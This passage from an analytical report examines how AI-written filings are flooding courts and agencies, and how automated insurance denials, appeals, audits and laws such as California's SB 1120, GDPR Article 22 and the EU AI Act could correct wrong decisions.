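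Judges view the new filings less favorably. The judges' association says that people sometimes get advice from chatbots to file an urgent application before they have applied for the benefit. In Hesse, people send the court long AI-written replies that don't answer its questions, and they trust the chatbot's legal opinion more than the court's. Claimants there fully or partly won only 16 percent of the cases that judges decided in 2025. In Saxony, the success rate in such cases fell from 26.3 percent in 2022 to 21.2 percent in 2025, according to Medienservice Sachsen, the state government's press service.

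These success rates leave out cases that end without a ruling. Agencies in Saxony conceded 1,403 lawsuits in 2025, while claimants withdrew 5,643. Because ordinary lawsuits take so long, many that ended in 2025 began before the surge. Neither the advocacy groups' figures nor Saxony's therefore show whether the new cases are weaker.

Urgent applications would be a better test because courts decide them within weeks. If applications rise by 125 percent, more people will win than before unless the success rate falls by more than half, for instance from 16 percent to below 7. Courts could publish the monthly number of successful applications before and after the surge.

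Some people file weak applications even though they are owed money. Someone who qualifies for support but applies to the court before applying to the job center will lose, and will still need the support. The judges and the advocacy groups could therefore both be right about the same people. heise online's *Berlin Data Protection Authority*, which links a rise in submissions to chatbots, shows a similar need for advice. Of the 8,436 submissions the authority received from January to November 2025, 5,772 were requests for advice, not formal complaints.

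The judges' association proposes a simple online service that helps people file. With a question about whether applicants had already applied to the job center, the service could redirect some of them before a judge had to read anything. That would help them more than a fee meant to deter them from filing.

### Dutch objections to property valuations

Dutch municipalities estimate the value of every home each year, mainly for tax, and owners can object. Schmitz and colleagues count these objections among the more serious cases of flooding. But *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026), by the national regulator, the Waarderingskamer, reports that the number of homes under objection has fallen by two-thirds since 2023. The last column of the table is the difference between the first two.

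| Year | Homes under objection | Objections through no-cure-no-pay firms | Other objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 685,000 | 305,000 | 380,000 |
| 2024 | 355,000 | 188,000 | 167,000 |
| 2025 | 286,000 | 154,000 | 132,000 |
| 2026, early in the year | 220,000 | 36,000 | 184,000 |

No-cure-no-pay firms file objections for owners for free and earn their money from the legal costs that municipalities reimburse when an objection succeeds. They were filing in bulk before ChatGPT appeared. A law has reduced these reimbursements since 2024, and *Het was een fijn gesprek maar uw bezwaar helaas te laat* (2025), a Dutch legal article, concludes that the law seems to be reducing the number of cases as intended. The Waarderingskamer attributes most of this year's drop to the firms' lower activity. Making mass filing less profitable seems to have reduced the number of cases without charging owners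 anything.

The last column could reflect the use of AI. Other objections rose 39 percent between 2025 and 2026, while objections from the firms fell sharply. Some owners may have used a chatbot instead of a firm. But home values also rose by 10.6 percent on average, almost twice as much as the year before, which gave owners more reason to object. The regulator's report does not mention AI-written objections. Objections may also have become longer, which would count as flooding even though the total number fell.

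Owners contested the values of 3.3 percent of homes in 2025, and municipalities changed fewer than 1 percent of all home values as a result. That is fewer than a third of the contested values, but it could still mean tens of thousands of corrections.

### How governments can respond

Governments responded to the surge in 56 percent of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues found. They made requests harder to submit in 14 cases, made small changes to the service in 13, and introduced AI tools in 21. Australia considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests, and Japanese authorities blocked some internet addresses from commenting on an energy plan.

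The fastest responses tend to exclude the most people. This comparison draws on Schmitz and colleagues' and applies it to appeals:

| Response | Speed | Who might be shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Fast where a payment system exists | People with little money or small claims |
| Caps on number or length | Fast | People with several real disputes or a complicated case |
| Identity checks | Fast where most people have a digital ID, otherwise slow | People without an accepted ID or digital skills |
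| More staff | Slow, because of budgets and training | Nobody |
| AI review of appeals | Fast for simple tools, slow where the law must change | People with unusual facts that the software misses |
| Simpler rules and forms | Often years | People whose circumstances don't fit the form |

A fee can deter appeals that AI had made worthwhile. Suppose AI cuts the cost of appealing to $5 for the patient with the $200 blood test. With a 40 percent chance of winning, the appeal is worth $80, so the patient should appeal. An $80 fee raises the total cost to $85, which is more than the appeal is worth, so the patient gives up, just as when the appeal took four hours.

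If winners get the fee back, its expected cost falls to 60 percent of $80, or $48, and the appeal is again worth making. A patient with only a 10 percent chance still wouldn't appeal, because the appeal is worth $20 and would cost $77 on average. A refundable fee therefore discourages weak cases more than strong ones, but it still excludes people who can't spare $80 while they wait.

The Hessisches Landessozialgericht suggests reconsidering free court proceedings because claimants risk nothing by pursuing hopeless or even absurd cases. Poor claimants could apply for legal aid, as they can in other German courts. The court adds that fees would raise lawyers' pay, so more of them might take these cases and talk clients out of hopeless ones. But people on basic income support would have one more form to fill in, and someone at the court would have to assess it.

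Hiring more reviewers shuts nobody out, but Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that it only delays the problem. Naito calculates total work as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one takes. If that work grows by 30 percent a year, doubling reviewing capacity once offsets only 2.6 years of growth. Naito would instead limit incoming work using features that software can count, such as a submission's length, so that nobody has to judge its content first.

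The calculation is correct, but the assumption of steady growth fits appeals less well than it fits the patent applications and scientific papers that Naito also considers, because people can only appeal decisions they have received. In the example at the start of this section, first appeals can never exceed 100,000 a year, so an agency could eventually hire enough people to review them.

The length of an appeal has no such natural limit. Schmitz and colleagues report that some submissions to German social courts ran to more than 4,000 pages. A page limit could save reviewers a lot of time without turning anyone away, as long as reviewers can ask for more when a case needs it.

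Courts could also use AI to do some of the reading. The court in Hesse would like software to condense long submissions, verify the rulings they cite, and check applicants' income and assets. Checking whether a ruling exists is fairly safe, since a judge can confirm the result. Summaries are riskier because the judge may never learn what the software left out.

### Software on both sides

The Dutch municipality of Hollands Kroon has used software since February 2025 to read emailed objections to property valuations. The software identifies the home and the grounds for the objection, then suggests a reply, according to the municipality's *AIBezwaar taxation* (2026). If the owner used a chatbot, software drafted both the objection and the suggested reply.

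Health insurance is moving in the same direction, since AI developers sell to both hospitals and insurers. Software could settle their disputes in hours instead of months, which would save both sides money. But little is publicly known about the results when both sides use AI.

Even if software appealed every denial, insurers could still profit from wrong denials if the reviews missed enough mistakes. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies $200 claims and each appeal costs it $1 to process. If the review catches every mistake, the insurer loses $1 per wrong denial. If it catches half, the insurer gains an average of $99. If it repeats the check that led to the denial and catches nothing, the insurer gains $199.

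Google Search already receives automated requests on a much larger scale. Copyright owners asked it to remove more than 5 billion web addresses in 2025, up from 250,000 a year fifteen years earlier, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. Link-Busters, a company that works for book publishers, reported 3.2 billion of them. At ten seconds each, checking 5 billion addresses by hand would take about 7,700 people working full-time for a year, so software presumably makes most of the decisions.

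Google removed about 54 percent of the reported addresses from its results. Another 35 percent were not in its index yet, so it blocked them from appearing later. About 8 percent were duplicates, and Google took no action on the remaining 3 percent.

These are requests for an adverse decision, not appeals against one. Google can handle so many because each request identifies a specific web address, which software can look up and compare with earlier requests. A court can't process a 4,000-page submission that way.

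A mistaken removal harms the owner of the page. TorrentFreak says that Google usually notices when a request targets a well-known site such as Wikipedia, but small sites have less protection. If just 0.1 percent of the 2.7 billion removals were wrong, 2.7 million legitimate pages would have disappeared from the search results, and their owners could object only after noticing.

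## Remedies that change the cost of denying or appealing

If an insurer spends 5 cents on wrongly denying a $200 claim and the patient does not appeal, the insurer saves almost $200. Lawmakers can change this incentive by making denials more expensive to issue, making appeals cheaper, requiring insurers to correct wrong decisions without waiting for an appeal, or charging insurers for errors that nobody contested. AI tools that draft appeals already lower the cost of appealing, but only for people who know they can appeal.

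### Requiring a clinician to decide

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use software to help review requests for care, but the software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another clinician competent in the field must decide whether the care is medically necessary. Any AI tool the insurer uses must use the patient's own medical history, not just data about groups of patients.

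KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) describes similar laws in other states. Illinois requires a "clinical peer" to make medical denials, and Utah requires insurers to disclose that they use AI. In April 2026, Digital Health Insights counted nine states with laws on AI in coverage decisions. Under federal rules, a health care professional must review medical denials in Medicare Advantage, and plans cannot rely on an algorithm that ignores the patient's circumstances. Medicaid's rules require "an individual" with suitable expertise to make the denial but do not mention AI.

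Laws that require a clinician to make medical denials raise the cost of a denial only if the clinician spends time on it. Cigna's medical directors signed every denial from its PxDx system within seconds. California had required clinicians to make medical denials long before SB 1120, which sets no minimum time for a review.

Even a ten-minute review costing $25 would leave most wrong denials profitable. If, as before, 5 percent of patients appeal, half of them win, and each appeal costs the insurer $200, the insurer's expected gain from denying a $200 claim would fall from about $185 to $160. Denial would become unprofitable only for claims below about $36. Patients would benefit mainly if the doctor noticed mistakes, which depends on what the doctor reads. A doctor who sees only two codes will not find a symptom described in the medical record, however long the review takes.

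Regulators can count how many denials each doctor signs per hour to find reviews done in name only. Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an insurer's automated review system at any time. A doctor like the one at Cigna who signed 121,000 denials in two months would stand out. But a doctor can also leave a file open without reading it, so regulators would need to re-examine some denials too.

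There is little evidence on whether these laws reduce errors, and nobody appears to have compared error rates before and after a state adopted one. The Medicare Advantage rule took effect in January 2024, and in June insurers still reversed 95 percent of the nursing facility denials that people appealed, though five months may have been too short for plans to adjust.

Most of the state laws also cover only decisions about medical necessity, which made up about 5 percent of denials in the study the Commonwealth Fund cited. An insurer can still use software to reject a claim because the plan excludes the service or a form is incomplete. States also generally cannot apply these laws to health plans in which the employer pays workers' claims itself, because a federal law called ERISA overrides most state insurance rules for such plans. Most workers with employer coverage are in these plans, according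 to KFF.

ERISA itself gives those workers some protection by requiring a "full and fair" review of every claim. The US Department of Labor sued a large claims administrator for allegedly denying claims in bulk without considering each patient's medical needs. The settlement created a fund to compensate the patients. The government has not yet explained what a full and fair review requires when an insurer uses AI.

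### Testing the software first

*An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026) describes law professor Jennifer Oliva's proposal to regulate coverage software somewhat as the federal government regulates medical devices. A state office staffed with data scientists, health researchers and civil rights lawyers would have to validate an algorithm before anyone could use it, and would monitor it afterward. Patients could sue over violations.

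Examining an automated tool before an insurer uses it would raise the fixed cost of automation instead of the cost of each denial. One examination could find a faulty rule before it affected thousands of people, whereas a doctor reading one file at a time probably would not. But a validated tool could still do harm if the insurer used it on cases it was not designed for, or if clinicians followed it too closely.

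Oliva would place the duties on software vendors rather than health plans, partly to avoid ERISA. Courts might accept this because states already regulate other products that employer plans buy, but Oliva acknowledges that they might not. If they don't, Monahan says the law would still apply to Medicare Advantage, Medicaid plans and the employer plans that buy insurance. No state has tried the full proposal.

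### Could Washington override the states?

The Trump administration wants a national AI policy that would override "cumbersome" state laws. A December 2025 executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge some of these laws in court. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot override state laws by itself, though the threat of a lawsuit puts pressure on states.

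Congress could override state AI laws, but has not done so. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill, according to the Center for American Progress. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that in June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft that would block state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. That wording would probably not block SB 1120, which governs how insurers use AI. Oliva's proposal would be more vulnerable because it regulates the companies that build the software.

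A narrower bill on audits and transparency for developers of the most advanced models followed in July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By the end of July, 22 states had passed 33 laws on AI in health care this year (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). In early November there was still no comprehensive federal framework for medical AI.

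### Reasons people can use

For the patient with the $200 blood test, an appeal becomes worthwhile if it takes three hours instead of four. A letter that explains exactly what was missing could easily save that hour. Several laws now require better reasons or a human review:

| Law | What it gives people | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US prior authorization rule | A specific reason for each refusal, sent to the doctor | In force since January 2026 |
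| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Human intervention and a chance to contest fully automated decisions | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally applies, but rules it depends on start in December 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Human decisions on account closures, written reasons and a review | Countries had until December 2, 2026, to adopt national laws |

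The US rule covers Medicare Advantage, Medicaid and HealthCare.gov plans, but not most employer plans. It also leaves out prescription drugs and claims that an insurer denies after the patient has received care. The rule is too new for anyone to know whether better explanations of denials lead to more successful appeals. An insurer could also meet the requirement with a reason that is specific but not very helpful, such as naming a coverage policy without saying which of its conditions the patient didn't meet.

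Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions made solely by automated means, so an organization might try to avoid it by having a person approve the computer's answer. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023 by ruling that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on it to accept or refuse customers. The ruling helps when one company produces a score and another follows it, but outsiders may struggle to prove how heavily staff relied on the score.

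Article 86 of the AI Act avoids some of this difficulty because it covers decisions based on an AI system's output even when a person makes the final choice. But it applies only to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes systems for credit scoring, hiring, and pricing health insurance, and systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits. It does not specifically include private insurers' decisions on claims or platforms' removal of posts, though the Digital Services Act gives users separate rights against platforms.

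### What the EU postponed

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 86 was not postponed and has applied since August 2. But the rules that classify listed systems as high-risk now start on December 2, 2027, so people may not be able to use the right in Article 86 before then.

For systems already in use by that date, public authorities have until August 2, 2030, to comply. The Act will apply to older private systems only if their design changes significantly, so a bank that keeps its existing credit model might never have to explain it under Article 86.

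The Act also requires organizations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists this duty among those affected by the July changes. The delay also weakens Article 86, since people are unlikely to request an explanation of a system they don't know about.

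One reason for the postponement was that the technical standards companies need were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes more cosmetic than real and says the EU only gave itself more time. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, while supporters of stronger appeal rights have a different reason to be disappointed, because people now have to wait 16 months longer for an explanation.

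The Platform Work Directive goes further for people who find work through apps, such as drivers and couriers. Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The worker can ask for a review, and the company must answer in writing within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the company must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation. Countries have only just reached the deadline for adopting these rules, so there is no good evidence yet on how well they work.

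### A right to test the decision

An explanation can be accurate and still hide an error. Suppose a loan applicant earns $50,000 but the lender has recorded $30,000. The lender explains that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. The applicant concludes that the lender requires $55,000, when $35,000 would have been enough.

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* finds counterfactual explanations poorly suited to discovering errors in the data. It proposes letting people ask the system a limited number of their own questions. A loan applicant whose income was recorded wrongly could enter the correct figure, see that the software approves the loan, and use the result as evidence in an appeal.

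*Beyond Explanation* makes a similar proposal as part of a broader right to evidence. People could change the inputs and see how the output changes without learning how the model works. A patient's doctor could, for example, test whether PxDx would accept a different diagnosis code. When the stakes are high, a licensed representative might have to run the tests.

The paper supports its argument with 168 legal disputes about algorithms in 19 countries. Of the 120 that had ended, people who got at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109 (93 percent), while those who got none won 1 of 11 (9 percent).

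As the paper acknowledges, these numbers do not show that giving plaintiffs evidence would make them win. Courts may order disclosure in stronger cases, and only 11 of the finished cases involved plaintiffs with no evidence, so one more victory in that group would have doubled its success rate. The author alone classified all the cases and counted plaintiffs as having some access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. Plaintiffs with strong cases can do that more easily, so the measure of access partly measures the strength of the case.

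Evidence also doesn't help if the law gives people no claim. In all six cases about platforms' liability, plaintiffs had full evidence about the algorithm and lost anyway, because US law shields platforms from many lawsuits over what users post.

A right to run tests could also help dishonest people, who could try different answers until the system approved one. Limiting the number of tests would reduce this risk, but people could pool their results. The right is easier to justify for a medical coverage rule, which patients are supposed to be able to satisfy, than for a spam filter.

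### Review without a second appeal

When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to independent review, which removes one of the points at which people give up. Plans upheld about 91,000 denials on appeal in 2024. If patients had needed to request the independent review themselves, and had done so at the 4 percent rate of marketplace patients, only about 3,600 of those denials would have been reviewed.

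Plans may also reverse more denials themselves because they know this review could follow, but comparing marketplace and Medicare Advantage plans can't prove this because they differ in too many other ways.

The main weakness is that a patient still has to make the first appeal. In 2024 nobody appealed about 3.6 million denials. If an independent review cost $200, reviewing them all would have cost about $720 million. If one in ten of the denials was wrong, each correction would have cost $2,000. That is worth paying to correct the denial of a $16,000 nursing facility stay but not of a $200 blood test, so it would make more sense to review only denials of expensive care without waiting for an appeal.

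### Keeping payments going until a hearing

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that New York City could not stop a family's welfare payments without first holding a hearing. The city had let people object in writing, but held a full hearing only after it had cut off the money. The Court required notice of the reasons, a chance to speak in person and question witnesses, and an impartial decision-maker.

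Continuing the payments during an appeal makes it easier to appeal, because people don't have to find money for food and rent at the same time. It also gives the agency a reason to hold hearings promptly, since it must keep paying until the case is decided. Under a similar Medicaid rule, a patient who requests a hearing before a cut takes effect usually keeps the coverage until the decision, but the state may try to recover the cost if the patient loses. That risk can deter people with good cases from appealing, much as the risk of a copyright strike can on YouTube.

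The UK's child benefit checks give a rough idea of the tradeoff. In the first full round, 61 percent of the claimants whose payments HMRC had suspended were eligible. Suppose 100 such families receive £100 a month each and checking takes three months. If the agency stops the money first, it withholds £18,300 from 61 eligible families. If it keeps paying, it sends £11,700 to 39 ineligible ones and may get some of it back. Losing £300 also harms an eligible family more than it harms the government. If only 5 of the 100 were eligible, the case for continuing to pay would be much weaker.

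### Correcting everyone with the same problem

One successful appeal could help everyone affected by the same faulty rule. Suppose the rule wrongly denies 1,000 claims, and each patient has a 0.3 percent chance of appealing and winning. About three patients get their money. But if the insurer had to correct every similar claim after a single reversal, all 1,000 would be paid unless nobody won. The chance of that is

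0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 5 percent

Even a very low appeal rate could be enough to correct a widespread error if reviewers look for its cause, but they often have little time to do so. An insurer could also avoid examining the rule behind the denials by describing each reversal as an exception due to new documents.

The US Social Security Administration has a limited duty of this kind. In the early 1980s, it often applied a court ruling only to the person who had sued and kept its old policy for everyone else, as Australia's welfare department later did with Robodebt. Under regulations it adopted in 1990, it must normally apply a federal appeals court's interpretation to other people in the same region. People it turned down between the court's decision and the new policy can have their cases reconsidered, but only if they ask. The duty does not cover errors corrected by a judge inside the agency.

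### Auditing decisions nobody appealed

An audit that includes unappealed decisions can estimate the error rate directly. It could work like this:

1. A regulator draws a random sample of 400 denials from everything the insurer denied that year, whether or not anyone appealed.
2. Independent experts review each case without knowing whether a person or software made the decision.
3. They find that 52 of the 400 denials, or 13 percent, were wrong.
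4. The insurer pays those 52 claims and looks for the causes of the errors.
5. The regulator publishes the estimated error rate and its margin of error.

With a sample size of n and a measured error rate of e, the 95 percent confidence interval is approximately

e ± 1.96 × √(e(1 − e) / n)

For a sample of 400 denials with an error rate of 13 percent, the margin of error is 3.3 percentage points, so the rate among all denials is probably between 10 and 16 percent. If a reversal counts as an error, the 380,500 reversals in Medicare Advantage in 2024 show only that the error rate there was above 9 percent.

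The margin of error hardly depends on the total number of denials, so auditing 400 cases is enough for an insurer that issues 4 million. If experts spent an hour on each case at $150 an hour, the audit would cost $60,000, or 1.5 cents per denial issued. At the same rate, a ten-minute review of every denial would cost $100 million.

But the audit would directly correct only 52 errors. Other patients would benefit only if the insurer fixed the causes. A sample of 400 would have about a two in three chance of missing a fault that affected one denial in 1,000. Appeals are better at finding rare faults that affect many people in total, so audits cannot replace them. A regulator would need a larger sample to test whether an insurer makes more mistakes with patients who seldom appeal. With 200 patients in each group, it could easily miss a difference of less than 7 percentage points.

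The audit's results also depend on who defines an error. Reviewers who saw only the insurer's file would miss any evidence the insurer had failed to request. The auditor could report separately how many decisions were wrong based on the original file and how many people qualified once all the records were available.

The US food stamp program shows that routine audits are possible. State agencies review random samples of their cases, including applications they refused and benefits they stopped, and the federal government publishes the error rates. But the financial penalties depend on errors in the amounts paid to families who receive benefits, so wrongly refusing a family doesn't count toward the rate that triggers them. Under a 2025 law, states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more are due to start paying part of the benefit costs from fiscal year 2028. That gives states more reason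 to avoid overpaying and less reason to avoid turning away people who qualify.

### Charging for wrong denials

Regulators could charge insurers for each reversed denial, but the charge would have to be very large to make wrong denials unprofitable. The minimum is

F = (V(1 − a·s) − a·r) / (a·s)

where V is again the claim's value, a the appeal rate for wrong denials, s the chance of success and r the cost of handling an appeal. If the claim is worth $200, 11.5 percent of patients appeal, all of them win, and each appeal costs $200 to handle, the charge must be at least about $1,340. If only 0.3 percent appeal, it must be more than $66,000.

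A charge on reversals would also encourage insurers to uphold denials they would otherwise correct. Regulators could avoid this by charging insurers only when an independent reviewer reverses the denial. Insurers would then have a reason to fix their mistakes on internal appeal, but would also benefit from making independent review harder to reach.

Basing the charge on an audit solves much of the problem, because the amount no longer depends on who appeals. If an insurer issues 100,000 denials of $200 each and an audit finds 13 percent wrong, the insurer has kept about $2.6 million that it owed. Charging for 9.7 percent, the low end of the confidence interval, would come to about $1.9 million and allow for some sampling error.

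Medicare already uses this method against doctors. When a sample of bills shows a high level of overpayment, its contractors can apply the result to all of the doctor's similar claims and demand the total. No comparable rule appears to make insurers repay the estimated value of all their wrong denials. The rule for WISeR contractors comes somewhat closer, since they lose their share of the savings when an appeal reverses a denial, but that depends on somebody appealing.

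### How much procedure a person is due

US courts don't require a hearing before every adverse decision. George Eldridge had received disability benefits for about four years when the Social Security Administration decided, using a questionnaire and medical reports, that he was no longer disabled. Eldridge argued that he should have had a hearing before the payments stopped. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court disagreed, after weighing:

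- how much the decision affects the person
- the risk of a wrong decision, and how much an additional safeguard would reduce it
- the government's interests, including what the safeguard would cost

The Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need. It also thought written medical reports were a fairly reliable basis for a decision.

The two sides disagreed about the error rate. The reversal rate was 58.6 percent when counting only people who had pursued an appeal, and 3.3 percent when also counting decisions that nobody had appealed. The Court cautioned that bare statistics rarely show whether a process is fair, but considered the overall reversal rate relevant. Using that rate to measure error assumes that every unappealed decision was correct. An audit of a random sample of decisions would have given the Court a much better measure of the risk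 of error.

In money terms, a safeguard is worth adding when

(e₀ − e₁) × H > C

where e₀ and e₁ are the error rates without and with it, H is the average harm of an error, and C is the safeguard's cost per decision. The Court did not write the test as a formula, and dignity or pain is hard to put into H. The formula does show why a cheaper review could change the answer.

When 13 percent of $200 denials are wrong, having a doctor spend ten minutes on each one is barely worth the cost. Screening the denials with AI first can make the review clearly worthwhile. Suppose AI checks 1,000 of them for 55 cents each and flags half of the 130 wrong ones, along with 10 percent of the correct ones. A doctor then reads only the 152 flagged files. The total cost is about $4,350, and patients recover $13,000 if the doctor confirms every flagged error. The other half of the errors remain uncorrected.

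It is an assumption that AI would find half of the errors. A tool that reads the same incomplete file as the original software may repeat its mistakes, and an agency may be tempted to use the tool to confirm denials instead of questioning them. Agencies could estimate how many errors the AI misses by having experts review a random sample of the files it did not flag.

Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that AI could also make it cheaper for courts to oversee agencies. An agency would document what each AI system is for, how it performed in tests and when it changed. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards. One audit can cover many decisions, so the cost of oversight would grow more slowly than the number of decisions. This addresses Citron's worry that having an expert examine the software seems far too expensive in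 a hearing about one person's food stamps.

But an audit of the whole system can't establish whether it was right about a particular person. If a system is correct 95 percent of the time, a court that defers to it still needs a way to help people in the other 5 percent of cases. The constitutional test also binds only the government, so private insurers and platforms have to provide such procedures only when a contract, statute or regulation requires them.

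### How organizations might respond

Safeguards can cause delays even when each one seems reasonable. In Caputo's example, changing one number in a US air pollution limit took three years and involved 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. A patient waiting for surgery could be worse off if several people have to sign every decision. Automating only the clear approvals, as Mello and colleagues propose for insurers, would avoid much of this delay.

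Fraud is a stronger objection to some remedies than to others. If payments continue during an appeal, ineligible claimants keep receiving money until the appeal ends, and fraudsters can use detailed reasons for a denial to pass next time. Random audits have neither problem, and auditors who sample both approvals and denials can find fraud as well as wrongful denials.

Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in *Goldberg*, predicted that the ruling would hurt some of the people it was meant to help. If a government could not stop payments quickly, he argued, it would investigate applicants exhaustively before paying them anything, and people in need would wait longer. His prediction is plausible wherever the law protects current recipients better than applicants. Agencies could test it by comparing refusal rates and waiting times for new applicants before and after a rule like the one in *Goldberg*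 takes effect.

An insurer could respond similarly to a law that makes medical denials expensive. It could stop covering a treatment, and software could then reject every claim for it without a doctor's review. Patients would have less to gain from appealing, since external review is mainly for medical judgments. The insurer's measured error rate might even fall, because the denials would be correct under the new rules.
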